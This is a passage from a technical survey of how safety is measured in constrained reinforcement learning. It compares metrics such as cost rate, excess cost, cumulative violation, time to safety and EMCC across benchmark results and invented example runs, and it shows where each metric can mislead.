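| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: largest violation | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: largest violation |
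|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
| SAC with a high fixed penalty | 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

On the vehicle task, CPO was safe in more than twice as many episodes as SAC-Lagrangian, but its worst episode took the vehicle 77 metres beyond the permitted strip. An evaluation therefore needs to report both the share of safe episodes and the size of the worst violation. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian both aim to limit expected cost, not to prevent every violation, so their low shares of safe episodes do not mean that they failed to meet their own objective.

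The large number of episodes matters for the drone result with the high penalty, because about one episode in a thousand was unsafe, by at most 4 millimetres. If Yun and colleagues had run ten episodes per seed, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

On the vehicle task, the high penalty matched the record of Yun and colleagues' method, but only their method comes with a guarantee. At every step, it simulates a backup policy that steers towards a small region known to be safe, and it changes the proposed action just enough that the backup can still reach that region. The proof assumes a known, deterministic model of the system and a starting state from which the backup works. Under those assumptions, it guarantees safety in every episode, which testing could not establish.

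Testing is still useful here because the assumptions can fail. MPS, another method classed as provably safe, was safe in only 97.8% of vehicle episodes under the test conditions. When Yun and colleagues removed the action-correcting layer from their trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

The sample of training runs is much smaller than the sample of episodes. For each tested policy, 1,000 episodes without a violation put the violation probability below 0.3%. But if someone trains an eleventh policy, the evidence about it comes from only ten runs. Even if all ten produced safe policies, up to 26% of runs could still produce an unsafe one. A guarantee for the new policy has to account for that uncertainty, or the tester has to test the new policy as well.

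### Limits that make no difference

A policy can satisfy the constraint just because the task makes it easy. A limit binds if the best policy for reward alone would exceed it. If it doesn't bind, the constrained problem has the same solution as the unconstrained one, and staying under the limit is no evidence that an algorithm can handle constraints.

In CRAX, unconstrained PPO met the cost limit on the easiest levels of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. In Humanoid Height, a simulated human figure has to move forward under a low ceiling, and PPO finished the easiest level with a cost of 20.2. None of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues followed through training ever exceeded the limit on either task. In their results, PPO counts as the best safe method on the easiest level of Humanoid Height and the middle level of Walker Pathway.

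On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 2,793 with a cost of 6.4, while PPO reached a reward of 5,230. The cost limit cannot have required the lower reward, because PPO's policy also met the limit. Whatever caused the gap, the comparison on this task reflects how well each method learned to move forward rather than how safe it was.

However, running one unconstrained algorithm is not a reliable test of whether a limit binds, because it may not find the policies that earn the most reward and break the constraint. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on the same level of Humanoid Height. A limit that looks irrelevant with today's algorithms may therefore start to matter with a better algorithm. It may also start to matter when the task gets harder. As Tomilin and colleagues lowered the ceiling from 1.30 metres to 1.15 and then 1.00, PPO's cost rose to 52.1 and 53.8.

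The same cost limit can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. CRAX uses a limit of 25 on every task, but its episodes last from 200 steps on Reacher Reach to 2,000 on Humanoid Velocity, so the average cost allowed per step falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. Tasks also measure cost differently. Some add a fixed amount for each unsafe step, while others add more the deeper a robot's foot lands in a hazard. Episodes that end early, for example because the robot falls, leave less time to incur cost.

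### Testing at several limits

Satisfying the constraint at one cost limit is little evidence that an algorithm would satisfy it at another. An algorithm that always ends with a cost of about 20 satisfies a limit of 25 but not 15, and a single test at 25 cannot distinguish it from one that responds to the limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost adapted to the limit on all tasks. They did not vary the limit for the other algorithms, so their results don't show whether the best method at 25 would still be the best at 15.

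Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made several limits part of the standard test. Their benchmark, DSRL, is for offline learning, in which an agent learns from stored records of behaviour and takes no actions of its own during training. To put different limits on one scale, they use a normalised cost:

$$\bar{J}_c = \frac{J_c + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon},$$

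where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a value of 1 means that the agent is exactly at the limit, and 1.5 means that it is 50% over. At a limit of zero, the size of the score depends almost entirely on $\epsilon$. A cost of 2 gives a normalised cost of 3 if $\epsilon$ is 1, and 21 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

Liu and colleagues test each algorithm with three limits, three seeds and 20 episodes. They average the normalised costs and call the agent safe if the result is below 1. Suppose the limits are 10, 20 and 40, and an algorithm ignores them and always produces a policy with a cost of 15:

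| Limit | Cost | Cost divided by limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 15 | 0.38 |
| Average | 15 | **0.88** |

The algorithm counts as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 50% and ignores the limits entirely. With these three limits, any constant cost below their harmonic mean, 17.1, would pass. The unused budget at the loose limits offsets the excess at the tight one, which is probably where a designer most needs to know the result. Reporting all three ratios, or just the largest (1.5 here), would avoid this problem.

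Averaging over tasks can hide failures in the same way. Constrained Decision Transformer, one of the algorithms in DSRL, had an average normalised cost of 1.01 over 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks, just above the limit of 1. It exceeded the limit by 12% to 68% on nine of those tasks, and on two others its cost was below a tenth of the limit.

Most offline algorithms need a new training run for each limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that take the limit as an input, so a designer can change it without retraining. Constrained Decision Transformer works this way. From stored records, it learns to predict which actions led to a given total reward and total cost. The designer then enters a high reward and a low cost, and the network produces actions to match.

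This training teaches the policy to match a requested cost, although a constraint only requires the cost to stay within a limit. The stored records may also contain few episodes that combine high reward with low cost. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the totals the designer requests and those the policy produces, and the bound grows as such episodes become rarer. Their method adds a cost penalty whose weight adapts during training, and they test a single policy at several limits on DSRL. For policies of this kind, the useful result is the actual cost at each requested limit, particularly at limits so low that the stored records contain few examples.

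## Cost rate as a measure of safety regret

The return and the cost of the final policy leave out everything that happened before training ended. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark that reports all three measures, trained a robot arm with three joints to reach a series of targets while avoiding eight hazards. These are some of their results, averaged over two training runs:

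| Method | Final return | Final episodic cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, which ignores cost | 19.9 | 23.9 | 0.0293 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.0057 |
| TRPO with a safety layer | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.0115 |

The safety layer, a method from Dalal and colleagues, corrects each action before the agent carries it out. Its final policy was the safest of the three, with less than a quarter of TRPO-Lagrangian's cost. But its cost rate was twice TRPO-Lagrangian's, with about 69,000 units of cost over six million training steps compared with 34,000. The likely cause is a warm-up phase. The layer needs cost data before it can correct anything, and Zhao and colleagues collected that data by running plain TRPO for the first third of training. At TRPO's average cost rate, the warm-up alone would account for about 85% of the safety layer's total cost.

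### Definition and the check against the limit

Suppose a training run has $E$ episodes, and episode $e$ has $T_e$ steps and a total cost of $C_e$. The cost rate is the total cost divided by the total number of steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{E} C_e}{\sum_{e=1}^{E} T_e}.$$

If every step has a cost of either 0 or 1, $\rho_c$ is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe. Safety Gym's evaluation uses such costs, so a step on which the robot touches two dangerous objects at once still has a cost of 1.

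Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length, $T_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e T_e$, cancels the number of steps and leaves the average cost of an episode:

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} = \frac{\sum_e C_e}{\sum_e T_e}\cdot\frac{\sum_e T_e}{E} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} C_e.$$

The average cost per training episode was therefore within the limit exactly when $\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} \le d$. With Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must be at most $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$.

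This is a much weaker condition than staying within the limit throughout training. $J_c$ averages over the episodes of one policy, while $\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}}$ averages over the episodes of every policy in the run, so safe policies late in training can make up for unsafe ones at the start.

The check also requires the actual average episode length, which can be well below the maximum if episodes end when a robot falls. If half the episodes last 200 steps and half last the maximum of 1,000, the average is 600, and a limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of about 0.042. Someone who divided by 1,000 instead would get 0.025 and reject runs that met the limit.

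Ray and colleagues divide each cost rate by unconstrained PPO's on the same task, as they do with returns. Over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, the average was 1.004 for TRPO, 0.646 for CPO, 0.265 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.245 for PPO-Lagrangian. The Lagrangian methods had roughly a quarter of PPO's unsafe steps. The normalised figure does not show whether a run met the limit, because that also depends on PPO's cost rate. For example, a value of 0.25 means a cost rate of 0.02 if PPO's was 0.08, which is within the limit, but 0.05 if PPO's was 0.2, which exceeds it.

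### Three runs with the same cost rate

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several arguments for it. Three invented runs help test these arguments. Each has a cost limit of 25 and lasts 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, the same length as Ray and colleagues' runs with their simplest robot.

| Run | Cost per episode | Total cost | $\rho_c$ | Cost of the last episode |
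|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 every time | 250,000 | 0.025 | 25 |
| B | alternates between 0 and 50 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0 or 50 |
| C | 250 for the first 1,000 episodes, then 0 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 0 |

Ray and colleagues' main argument for cost rate is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events occurred. For runs of equal length, this is true by definition. The robot spent 250,000 steps in hazards in each of the three runs, so if the harm lies in those steps, the runs should get the same score.

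However, the number of unsafe steps can differ from the number of accidents. A robot that drives into a hazard and stays there for 50 steps has the same cost as one that clips the edges of 50 hazards for a step each. The second robot has probably done more damage if the hazards represent wet paint, but the two may be about equally bad if they represent fires. The cost function has to account for this difference, because no way of adding up costs afterwards can correct for counting the wrong thing.

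They also argue that a rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. If someone stops run A after 5,000 episodes, its total cost is only 125,000, which makes it look twice as safe as the full run even though the agent behaved in exactly the same way. The cost rate is 0.025 in both cases.

Whether this is an advantage depends on the application. Suppose one method produces a usable policy after 2,000 episodes at a cost of 50 each, and another needs 10,000 episodes at 25 each. The faster method has twice the cost rate (0.05 compared with 0.025), but its total cost is 100,000, compared with 250,000 for the slower one. A company that will stop training once it has a working robot should prefer the faster method. Cost rate is more useful for a system that keeps learning throughout its service, because there is no final total to compare and the harm per hour of operation matters.

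### How longer training dilutes the rate

Cost rate has a serious weakness when runs differ in length, and run C shows it best. The agent does all its damage in the first 1,000 episodes, so the total never changes after that, but the rate keeps falling:

| Episodes of run C | Total cost | $\rho_c$ | Average cost per episode | Within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 250 | No |
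| 5,000 | 250,000 | 0.05 | 50 | No |
| 9,000 | 250,000 | 0.028 | 27.8 | No |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.025 | 25 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | Yes |

If a run is extended to ten times its length and the agent incurs no further cost, the cost rate falls from 0.025 to 0.0025, although the harm is the same. A researcher could therefore improve a method's cost rate just by continuing the run after the agent has finished learning.

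Ray and colleagues concede that comparisons between runs of very unequal length are imperfect, because a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training. But smaller differences in length can matter too. Run C fails the check at 9,000 episodes and passes it at 10,000, although nothing unsafe happens in between.

Their rule for ranking runs avoids the problem because it compares cost rates only between agents trained for the same number of steps. Total cost would then give the same ranking. The rate improves on the total only when runs differ in length, but it can also mislead in those cases.

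Training length can vary widely even within a single benchmark. Ray and colleagues trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. A cost rate of 0.025 therefore represents 250,000 unsafe steps for the simpler robots and 2.5 million for Doggo. Reporting the number of training steps with the rate mostly solves this problem, because readers can then calculate the total.

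### Should cost below the limit count?

Cost rate includes all cost, even from episodes that stayed within the limit. An alternative is to add up only the cost above the limit. If we take each episode's cost to be the policy's expected cost at the time, this total is 0 for run A, 125,000 for run B and 225,000 for run C.

Ray and colleagues prefer to count all cost because they argue that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. This is hard to dispute if each unit of cost is a collision with a person. The 25th collision in an episode does as much harm as the 26th, and run A should not get a perfect score after 250,000 collisions.

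Elsewhere, however, the same paper says that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make a system meaningfully safer. In a constrained problem, the limit $d$ marks this point. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades several goals off against one another.

The two positions conflict. Suppose two runs end with the same return, but one has a cost of 20 in every episode and the other a cost of 5. Both are always under the limit of 25, so by the saturation argument neither is usefully safer. But their cost rates are 0.020 and 0.005, so Ray and colleagues' ranking rule ranks the second run higher. The protocol is also inconsistent between training and deployment. A final policy with a cost of 5 ranks no higher than one with a cost of 20, since both satisfy the constraint,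 but the same reduction during training improves the score.

The best argument for counting all costs, even those within the limit, is that the limit is usually a compromise. A designer who accepts 25 hazard steps per episode has decided that the task is worth that much danger, but those steps are still dangerous. The designer may also be less willing to accept them in training, when the robot is not yet doing useful work. Small harms add up over thousands of episodes, and a limit on each episode does not cap their total.

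Total cost also does not depend on where the designer sets the limit. Safety Gym supplies the costs but lets users choose the limit $d$. If a user lowers it from 25 to 20, run A's excess cost rises from 0 to 50,000, even though the robot behaved the same. Researchers who use different limits can still compare their total costs.

Excess cost would also fail to measure some of the progress that Ray and colleagues hope for. Because model-free agents that store no past experience have to keep meeting unsafe events to learn about them, they find agents with a memory or a model of the environment especially interesting. Suppose such an agent learns to avoid hazards with 2 unsafe steps per episode, where an older method needs 20. This would be real progress in safe exploration, but with a limit of 25, excess cost would be zero for both.

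However, the designer asked the algorithm to maximise reward subject to $J_c \le d$, so if more risk allows more reward, the best policy will use the whole budget. A measure that counts all cost then penalises the algorithm for solving the problem it was given. It also favours agents that achieve very little. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0, but its normalised cost rate of 0.218 was lower than on either of the simpler robots, so the cost rate alone would suggest that it did best on Doggo.

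Excess cost is also the better measure when the limit is a margin of safety. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) considers a limit chosen to keep a system away from a catastrophe that must not happen even once, which means the agent has to satisfy the constraint at all times. Suppose cost measures the strain on a crane's cable during a shift, the cable recovers overnight, and a strain of 25 is safe with some margin. Run A is then acceptable however long it lasts, but the crane might drop its load in the first episode of run C. Two runs with the same total cost can carry different risks here, because the danger rises much faster than the cost.

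Achiam, who was one of the three authors of the Safety Gym paper, uses both measures in this thesis. One chapter repeats the defence of cost rate almost word for word. The next chapter develops the kind of controller that PPO-PID uses to adjust its penalty weight, and judges it by the sum of excess costs over the policies $\pi_k$ produced in training:

$$\sum_{k} \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr).$$

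The thesis does not discuss the change, but there is a good reason for it. Cost rate barely reflects the swings that the controller is meant to damp, because low-cost episodes cancel out high-cost ones. Excess cost, however, falls as soon as the swings get smaller.

Later papers differ in whether they count all cost or only cost above the limit. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* keeps the 2019 definition, total cost divided by total steps, and calls it "cost regret". Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use the same name for the sum of excess costs over training. Run A has a cost regret of 0.025 by the first definition and zero by the second, so readers need to check which formula a paper uses. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also count only excess cost, but divide it by the limit and by the length of training.

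The choice between total cost and cost above the limit should depend on what a unit of cost represents. If each unit is a separate harm, such as a collision or a broken object, the total is the right measure. If cost measures how close the system came to disaster, the part above the limit matters far more. Safety Gym does not settle which case applies. Its hazards are "dangerous areas to avoid", and Achiam describes them as crude representations of the hazards in real robotics. A paper can easily report both measures, since they come from the same record of costs.

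### Training experience and test episodes

Cost rate is meant to measure safe exploration, which concerns the harm an agent does while it learns. Ray and colleagues therefore count actual training experience and not only separate test episodes, in which the agent often chooses actions differently.

Training uses sampled actions, which add random variation that tests often leave out. Suppose a robot's intended route passes 10 centimetres from the edge of a hazard, and random variation shifts its path sideways with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The robot will enter the hazard on about 2.3% of passes. If it makes 20 passes per episode and each entry lasts 10 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, the average cost is about 4.5 per episode, or 45,000 over 10,000 episodes. Test episodes without the variation would show zero cost.

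The difference is usually largest early in training, when the agent explores most. It can also reverse if a robot without random movements gets stuck inside a hazard.

The effect of noise is hard to isolate because other things often change between training and testing. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports fewer safety errors in 50 test episodes than in training. The test policy used the mean action instead of a sampled one, but the paper attributes the improvement to a parameter that stays fixed during training, to save computation and encourage exploration, and adapts at test time. A count based on test episodes would have missed the extra errors in training, whatever their cause.

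Testing at intervals can also be misleading when a run changes quickly. In run B, the policy alternates between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50. Tests after every hundredth episode always fall at the same point in the cycle, so they give an estimated total cost of either 0 or 500,000. Real runs are less regular, but a short burst of dangerous behaviour can easily fall between two tests.

Separate tests are still better for some questions. Vignola and colleagues claim that every policy their agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. A single training episode gives a poor estimate of expected cost, so they average several separate evaluation episodes at each stage of learning. This is a reasonable way to check whether each policy was feasible, but it does not measure how much harm occurred during training, which is the sum of the costs the agent incurred.

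Tomilin and colleagues' measure is harder to justify on this point. They present it as the violation that accumulates during training, but calculate it from the policy's evaluated cost at successive points. If those evaluations differ from the training episodes, the measure describes the agent's policies at those points rather than the violations it committed during training.

Outside a simulator, test episodes can also cause harm. If a robot runs ten tests after every hundred training episodes, tests make up about 9% of its episodes, and a collision in a test can do as much damage as one in training. A complete count would include collisions from both.

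### Swings that the average hides

Ray and colleagues also concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They consider the unstable run clearly less desirable, which amounts to preferring run A to run B.

B does no more harm than A, since the two runs contain the same number of unsafe steps, but its result depends on luck. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, B has a 50% chance of delivering a policy with a cost of 50, twice the limit. Checking the final policy will catch this, but in the other half of cases B will have a final cost of zero and look better than A. B is also harder to supervise, because its recent behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next.

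Plotting the cost rate over time barely shows B's swings, because its running cost rate stays between 0.0249 and 0.0251 from the thousandth episode onwards. The same plot does reveal run C, whose rate starts at 0.25 and falls. Ray and colleagues also publish curves of episodic cost, but their algorithms collect at least 30 episodes between updates. B's cost would average 25 in every such batch, so only slower swings would be visible. Measures of spread or excess cost can quantify B's swings if they use the cost of each episode.

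These measures need more detailed records than the cost rate, which requires only a running total of cost and a count of steps. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies the worst episodes of constrained agents, partly using logs from OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning. Those logs contain the average cost per episode but not the cost of each one, so they could not be used to reconstruct how the worst cases had developed during training. Saving every episode's cost and length would take only 20,000 numbers for a run of 10,000 episodes.

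## Other measures of unsafe behaviour during training

The three example runs from the previous section have the same cost rate. Run A has a cost of 25, the limit, in every episode. Run B alternates between 0 and 50, and run C has a cost of 250 for the first tenth of training and 0 after that. Researchers have proposed several measures that distinguish runs like these, but which run is worst depends on the measure.

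### Cumulative violation

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use cumulative violation, which is the average excess cost over training as a fraction of the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(b-a)}\int_{a}^{b} \max\bigl(0,\; J_c(t) - d\bigr)\,dt.$$

The notation is the same as for reward efficiency, with episodic cost $J_c(t)$ in place of return. A score of 0 means that the policy never exceeded the limit during training, and 1 means that the average excess was as large as the limit.

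Run A scores 0. Run B exceeds the limit by 25 in half of its episodes, so its average excess is 12.5 and its score is 0.5. Run C exceeds the limit by 225 in a tenth of its episodes, so its average excess is 22.5 and its score is 0.9. Safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones under this measure, whereas they can under cost rate.

This only works if researchers calculate the excess for each run before averaging over seeds. If the limit is 25 and two runs have costs of 50 and 0, their average cost is 25, which shows no excess even though one run is at twice the limit.

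Cumulative violation has the same weakness as cost rate when runs differ in length. Extending run C to 100,000 safe episodes lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.09. Dividing by $d$ helps when tasks have different limits, but it also changes how much a unit of cost counts. Exceeding the limit by five collisions scores 1 if the limit is 5, but 0.2 if the limit is 25. The score is undefined when the limit is zero.

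Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation from the same runs as reward efficiency, averaging over ten seeds. P3O learned fast and usually exceeded the cost limit the most. On Humanoid Velocity, where the limit was 25, it exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. Training lasted 500 million steps and episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so P3O trained for at least 250,000 episodes and accumulated more than 6 million units of cost above the limit.

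All four methods met the limit on Humanoid Velocity by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. The final costs therefore do not show that the other three exceeded the limit earlier. FOCOPS barely learnt the task, so its perfect score is not evidence of careful exploration.

The measure also shows a difference between PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID, which finished Humanoid Velocity with nearly equal rewards. PPO-PID exceeded the limit by less during training on that task and on every other task where either method exceeded it, as its designers intended.

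All four methods noticeably exceeded the limit on Point Circle and on Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. That is probably true, but it applies to every task, so it does not explain why the violations were worse on these two.

### How often and by how much

Violation frequency, or violation rate, is the share of episodes in which cost exceeds the limit. It reverses the order of runs B and C:

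| Run | Cumulative violation | Violation frequency | Average excess in violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | none |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 25 |
| C | 0.9 | 10% | 225 |

Run B breaks the limit five times as often as run C, but by only a ninth as much. Multiplying the last two columns and dividing by the limit gives the cumulative violation, so reporting frequency and size separately gives readers more information than reporting only the combined figure.

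Unlike cost rate, violation frequency shows B's swings clearly. Its main weakness is that it changes abruptly at the limit. If the cost of every episode in run A rose from 25 to 26, its violation frequency would jump from 0% to 100%, while its cumulative violation would rise only to 0.04. A feasible policy whose cost varies symmetrically around an average of 25 will also exceed the limit in about half of its episodes.

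Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report how often and by how much their agents exceeded the limit during training. Their method adjusts the penalty weight with Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that estimates how noise and changes in the policy are affecting cost and corrects for them. The method tolerates some excess early on because its target starts near the agent's current cost and gradually tightens to $d$.

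They define violation magnitude as the average excess among violating episodes, but their published figures don't fit this definition. On Car Circle, in which a car drives around a circular track, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm TD3 had a violation rate of 53.0%, a magnitude of 17.2 and an average cost of 38.1. No episode can cost more than 25 plus its excess. If the magnitude covered only violating episodes, the average cost could therefore be at most

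$$25 + 0.53 \times 17.2 = 34.1,$$

which is well below 38.1. The published magnitudes appear to be averages over all training episodes, which makes them equivalent to cumulative violation multiplied by the limit.

The difference matters for the results. These are the figures for three ways of adjusting the penalty weight in PPO on Car Circle. The last column divides the magnitude by the violation rate to estimate the average excess in a violating episode:

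| Method | Violation rate | Published magnitude | Average cost | Estimated excess per violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 46.7% | 15.9 | 33.5 | 34 |
| PID | 52.8% | 12.3 | 31.2 | 23 |
| ADRC | 21.4% | 7.7 | 18.9 | 36 |

PID violated the limit more often than the ordinary Lagrangian method, but by less overall. ADRC had the lowest violation rate and the lowest published violation magnitude, but its violating episodes may have exceeded the limit by the most. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over five seeds, and the standard deviation of the violation rates between seeds was 13 to 20 percentage points. The order of PID and the ordinary Lagrangian method could easily change with more runs.

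The average excess over violating episodes can also get worse when a method improves. Suppose ten episodes exceed the limit, nine of them by 1 and one by 100. The average excess is 10.9. A better method that prevents the nine small violations but not the large one has an average excess of 100. Averaging over all episodes avoids this problem.

None of these measures includes reward. On a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit, replacing PID with ADRC in TRPO cut the violation rate from 39.3% to 0.9%, but it also cut the average reward by a quarter, from 1,448 to 1,081. Zhang and colleagues call the reward in their speed-limit tests comparable or strong, but a designer might not accept that loss for a robot whose average cost was already below the limit with PID.

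### How quickly an agent recovers

A violation frequency of 10% could mean one long violation or many short ones. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how long violations last. Its algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian only while the policy exceeds the cost limit. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, because a strong correction there could overshoot.

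They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and average the cost of the episodes in each epoch. If the average first exceeds the limit in epoch $s$ and returns to it in epoch $s'$, the time to safety is

$$\text{TTS} = s' - s.$$

CSPO was compared with five other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with five seeds each. CSPO had the shortest average time to safety on six tasks. On the other three, APPO did, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

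A short time to safety does not mean that violations are rare. In these two comparisons, the method that recovered faster also had more violations:

| Task | Method | Time to safety (epochs) | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | CSPO | 3.7 | 104 |
| Point Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.1 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah | CSPO | 8.2 | 40 |
| HalfCheetah | APPO | 3.2 | 84 |

In Point Button, a robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a speed limit. The number of violations seems to count epochs over the limit rather than separate lapses. On another task, FOCOPS had about 215 violations and an average time to safety of 21 epochs. That many separate lapses would fill about 4,600 epochs, but each run had only 500. If violations are counted in epochs, dividing them by the time to safety gives about 28 lapses for CSPO on Point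 Button and 16 for PPO-Lagrangian.

A policy that exceeds the limit in every other epoch has a time to safety of 1, the best possible score, although it is unsafe half the time. A policy with a single lapse of ten epochs scores 10. If a lapse continues until training ends, its recovery time is undefined, and leaving it out of the average would remove the most serious failure.

An agent can also recover quickly by giving up most of its reward, for example by standing still. Belouadah and colleagues therefore report reward preservation, the return after recovery divided by the return before it:

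$$\text{RP} = \frac{J_{\text{after}}}{J_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the agent lost no reward in becoming safe again. On the task of driving a simple robot to goals, the six algorithms had times to safety of 3 to 21 epochs and all scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so those that recovered quickly lost very little reward.

The ratio does not show how much reward there was to preserve. An agent that earns 1 before and after recovery scores the same as an agent that earns 25 both times. The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative. If the return improves from −2 to −1, reward preservation is 0.5, which looks like a loss of half the reward. On Car Button, PPO-PID scored 0.83, but its final return was −1.36. If its return was already negative during the recoveries, the score of 0.83 means reward improved.

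### When counting begins

Belouadah and colleagues calculate violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the first 3 million of 10 million steps. This suits their question of how well an algorithm controls cost once it has learnt something about the task. But their measure does not capture safe exploration, because it excludes the period when the agent has learnt least about what is dangerous.

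Run C has its 250,000 unsafe steps in the first 10% of training, so its violation frequency over this window is 0%. Half of Run B's episodes are at twice the limit, but Run B also scores 0% because its swings cancel out in the average over the 20 episodes of an epoch. All three example runs would therefore get a perfect score.

Averaging over a longer period hides more of the swings within it, and starting the measurement later leaves out more of the early harm. "Violation frequency" can therefore refer to quite different measures in different papers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count individual violating episodes over the whole of training.

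### Long, unbroken violations

The measures so far all treat an episode's cost as a single number, so one long stay in a hazard counts the same as many brief contacts. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that separates these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which is based on the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps.

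Their main reason is that a long violation is likely to do more harm than several brief ones. They also argue that the agent learns more about where the edge of a danger zone is from brief contacts along it. The second argument is about how useful the experience is, not how much harm it did.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues use the first, middle and last thirds, so that good behaviour later on cannot improve the score for the beginning.
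2. In each episode, find the longest series of consecutive steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each rollout, which is the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, keep only the highest of these values.
4. From all the rollouts in that part of training, keep a fixed share with the highest values, such as the worst 10%.
5. Average the values that remain.

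Suppose a 50-step episode has 12 unsafe steps. If they are consecutive, the episode's value in step 2 is 12/50, or 0.24. If they come in four separate groups of three, the value is 3/50, or 0.06. Suppose also that a third of training has 20 rollouts, of which 18 have a highest value of 0.1, one has 0.6 and one has 0.8. The worst 10% are the last two, so the EMCC is their average, 0.7. The average over all 20 would be 0.16.

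EMCC cannot be calculated from the cost of each episode, because it depends on the order of the steps. A run C episode with a cost of 250 could have a value of 0.25 or 0.001. Recording whether each step was unsafe takes one bit per step, or 1.25 megabytes for a run of 10 million steps.

### Testing EMCC on Circle2D

Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a set of simple tasks, to test the measure. The agent starts to the right of a circular danger zone and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The centre is off limits, but a safe corridor cuts into the circle from the left. The best safe policy goes around the circle and into the corridor. Harder levels have more gaps in the circle, where an agent can settle for a worse position. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and each step in contact with the zone adds 1 to the cost, which is limited to 5 per episode.

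These are some of the results on the hardest level, Circle2D-3, averaged over three seeds. WCSAC is a version of SAC-Lagrangian that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes:

| Method | EMCC in each third of training | Cost rate | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.11 | −19.2 | 8.3 |
| WCSAC | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.11 | −15.4 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.21 | −4.4 | 9.0 |

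CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but in the last third of training, the longest violations in CPO's worst rollouts lasted about 10 of the 50 steps, compared with about 25 for WCSAC. Cost rate doesn't capture the length of violations, which matters if staying in the unsafe zone is worse than touching it. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. However, WCSAC ended with a safe policy and a higher return, while CPO's final policy exceeded the limit.

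TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC of the three in every third of training, yet it learnt to ignore the danger zone. Its agent goes straight across the zone to the reward, which takes about nine steps ($9/50 = 0.18$). It therefore gets a good EMCC while breaking the limit in the same way in episode after episode. Its cost rate, nearly twice that of the others, is a much better warning of this behaviour.

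Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and advise reading EMCC together with the curve of episodic cost. A low, steady EMCC with a steady cost above the limit suggests that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. This advice is sensible, but it means that a low EMCC alone is not evidence of safety.

### Where EMCC and cost rate disagree

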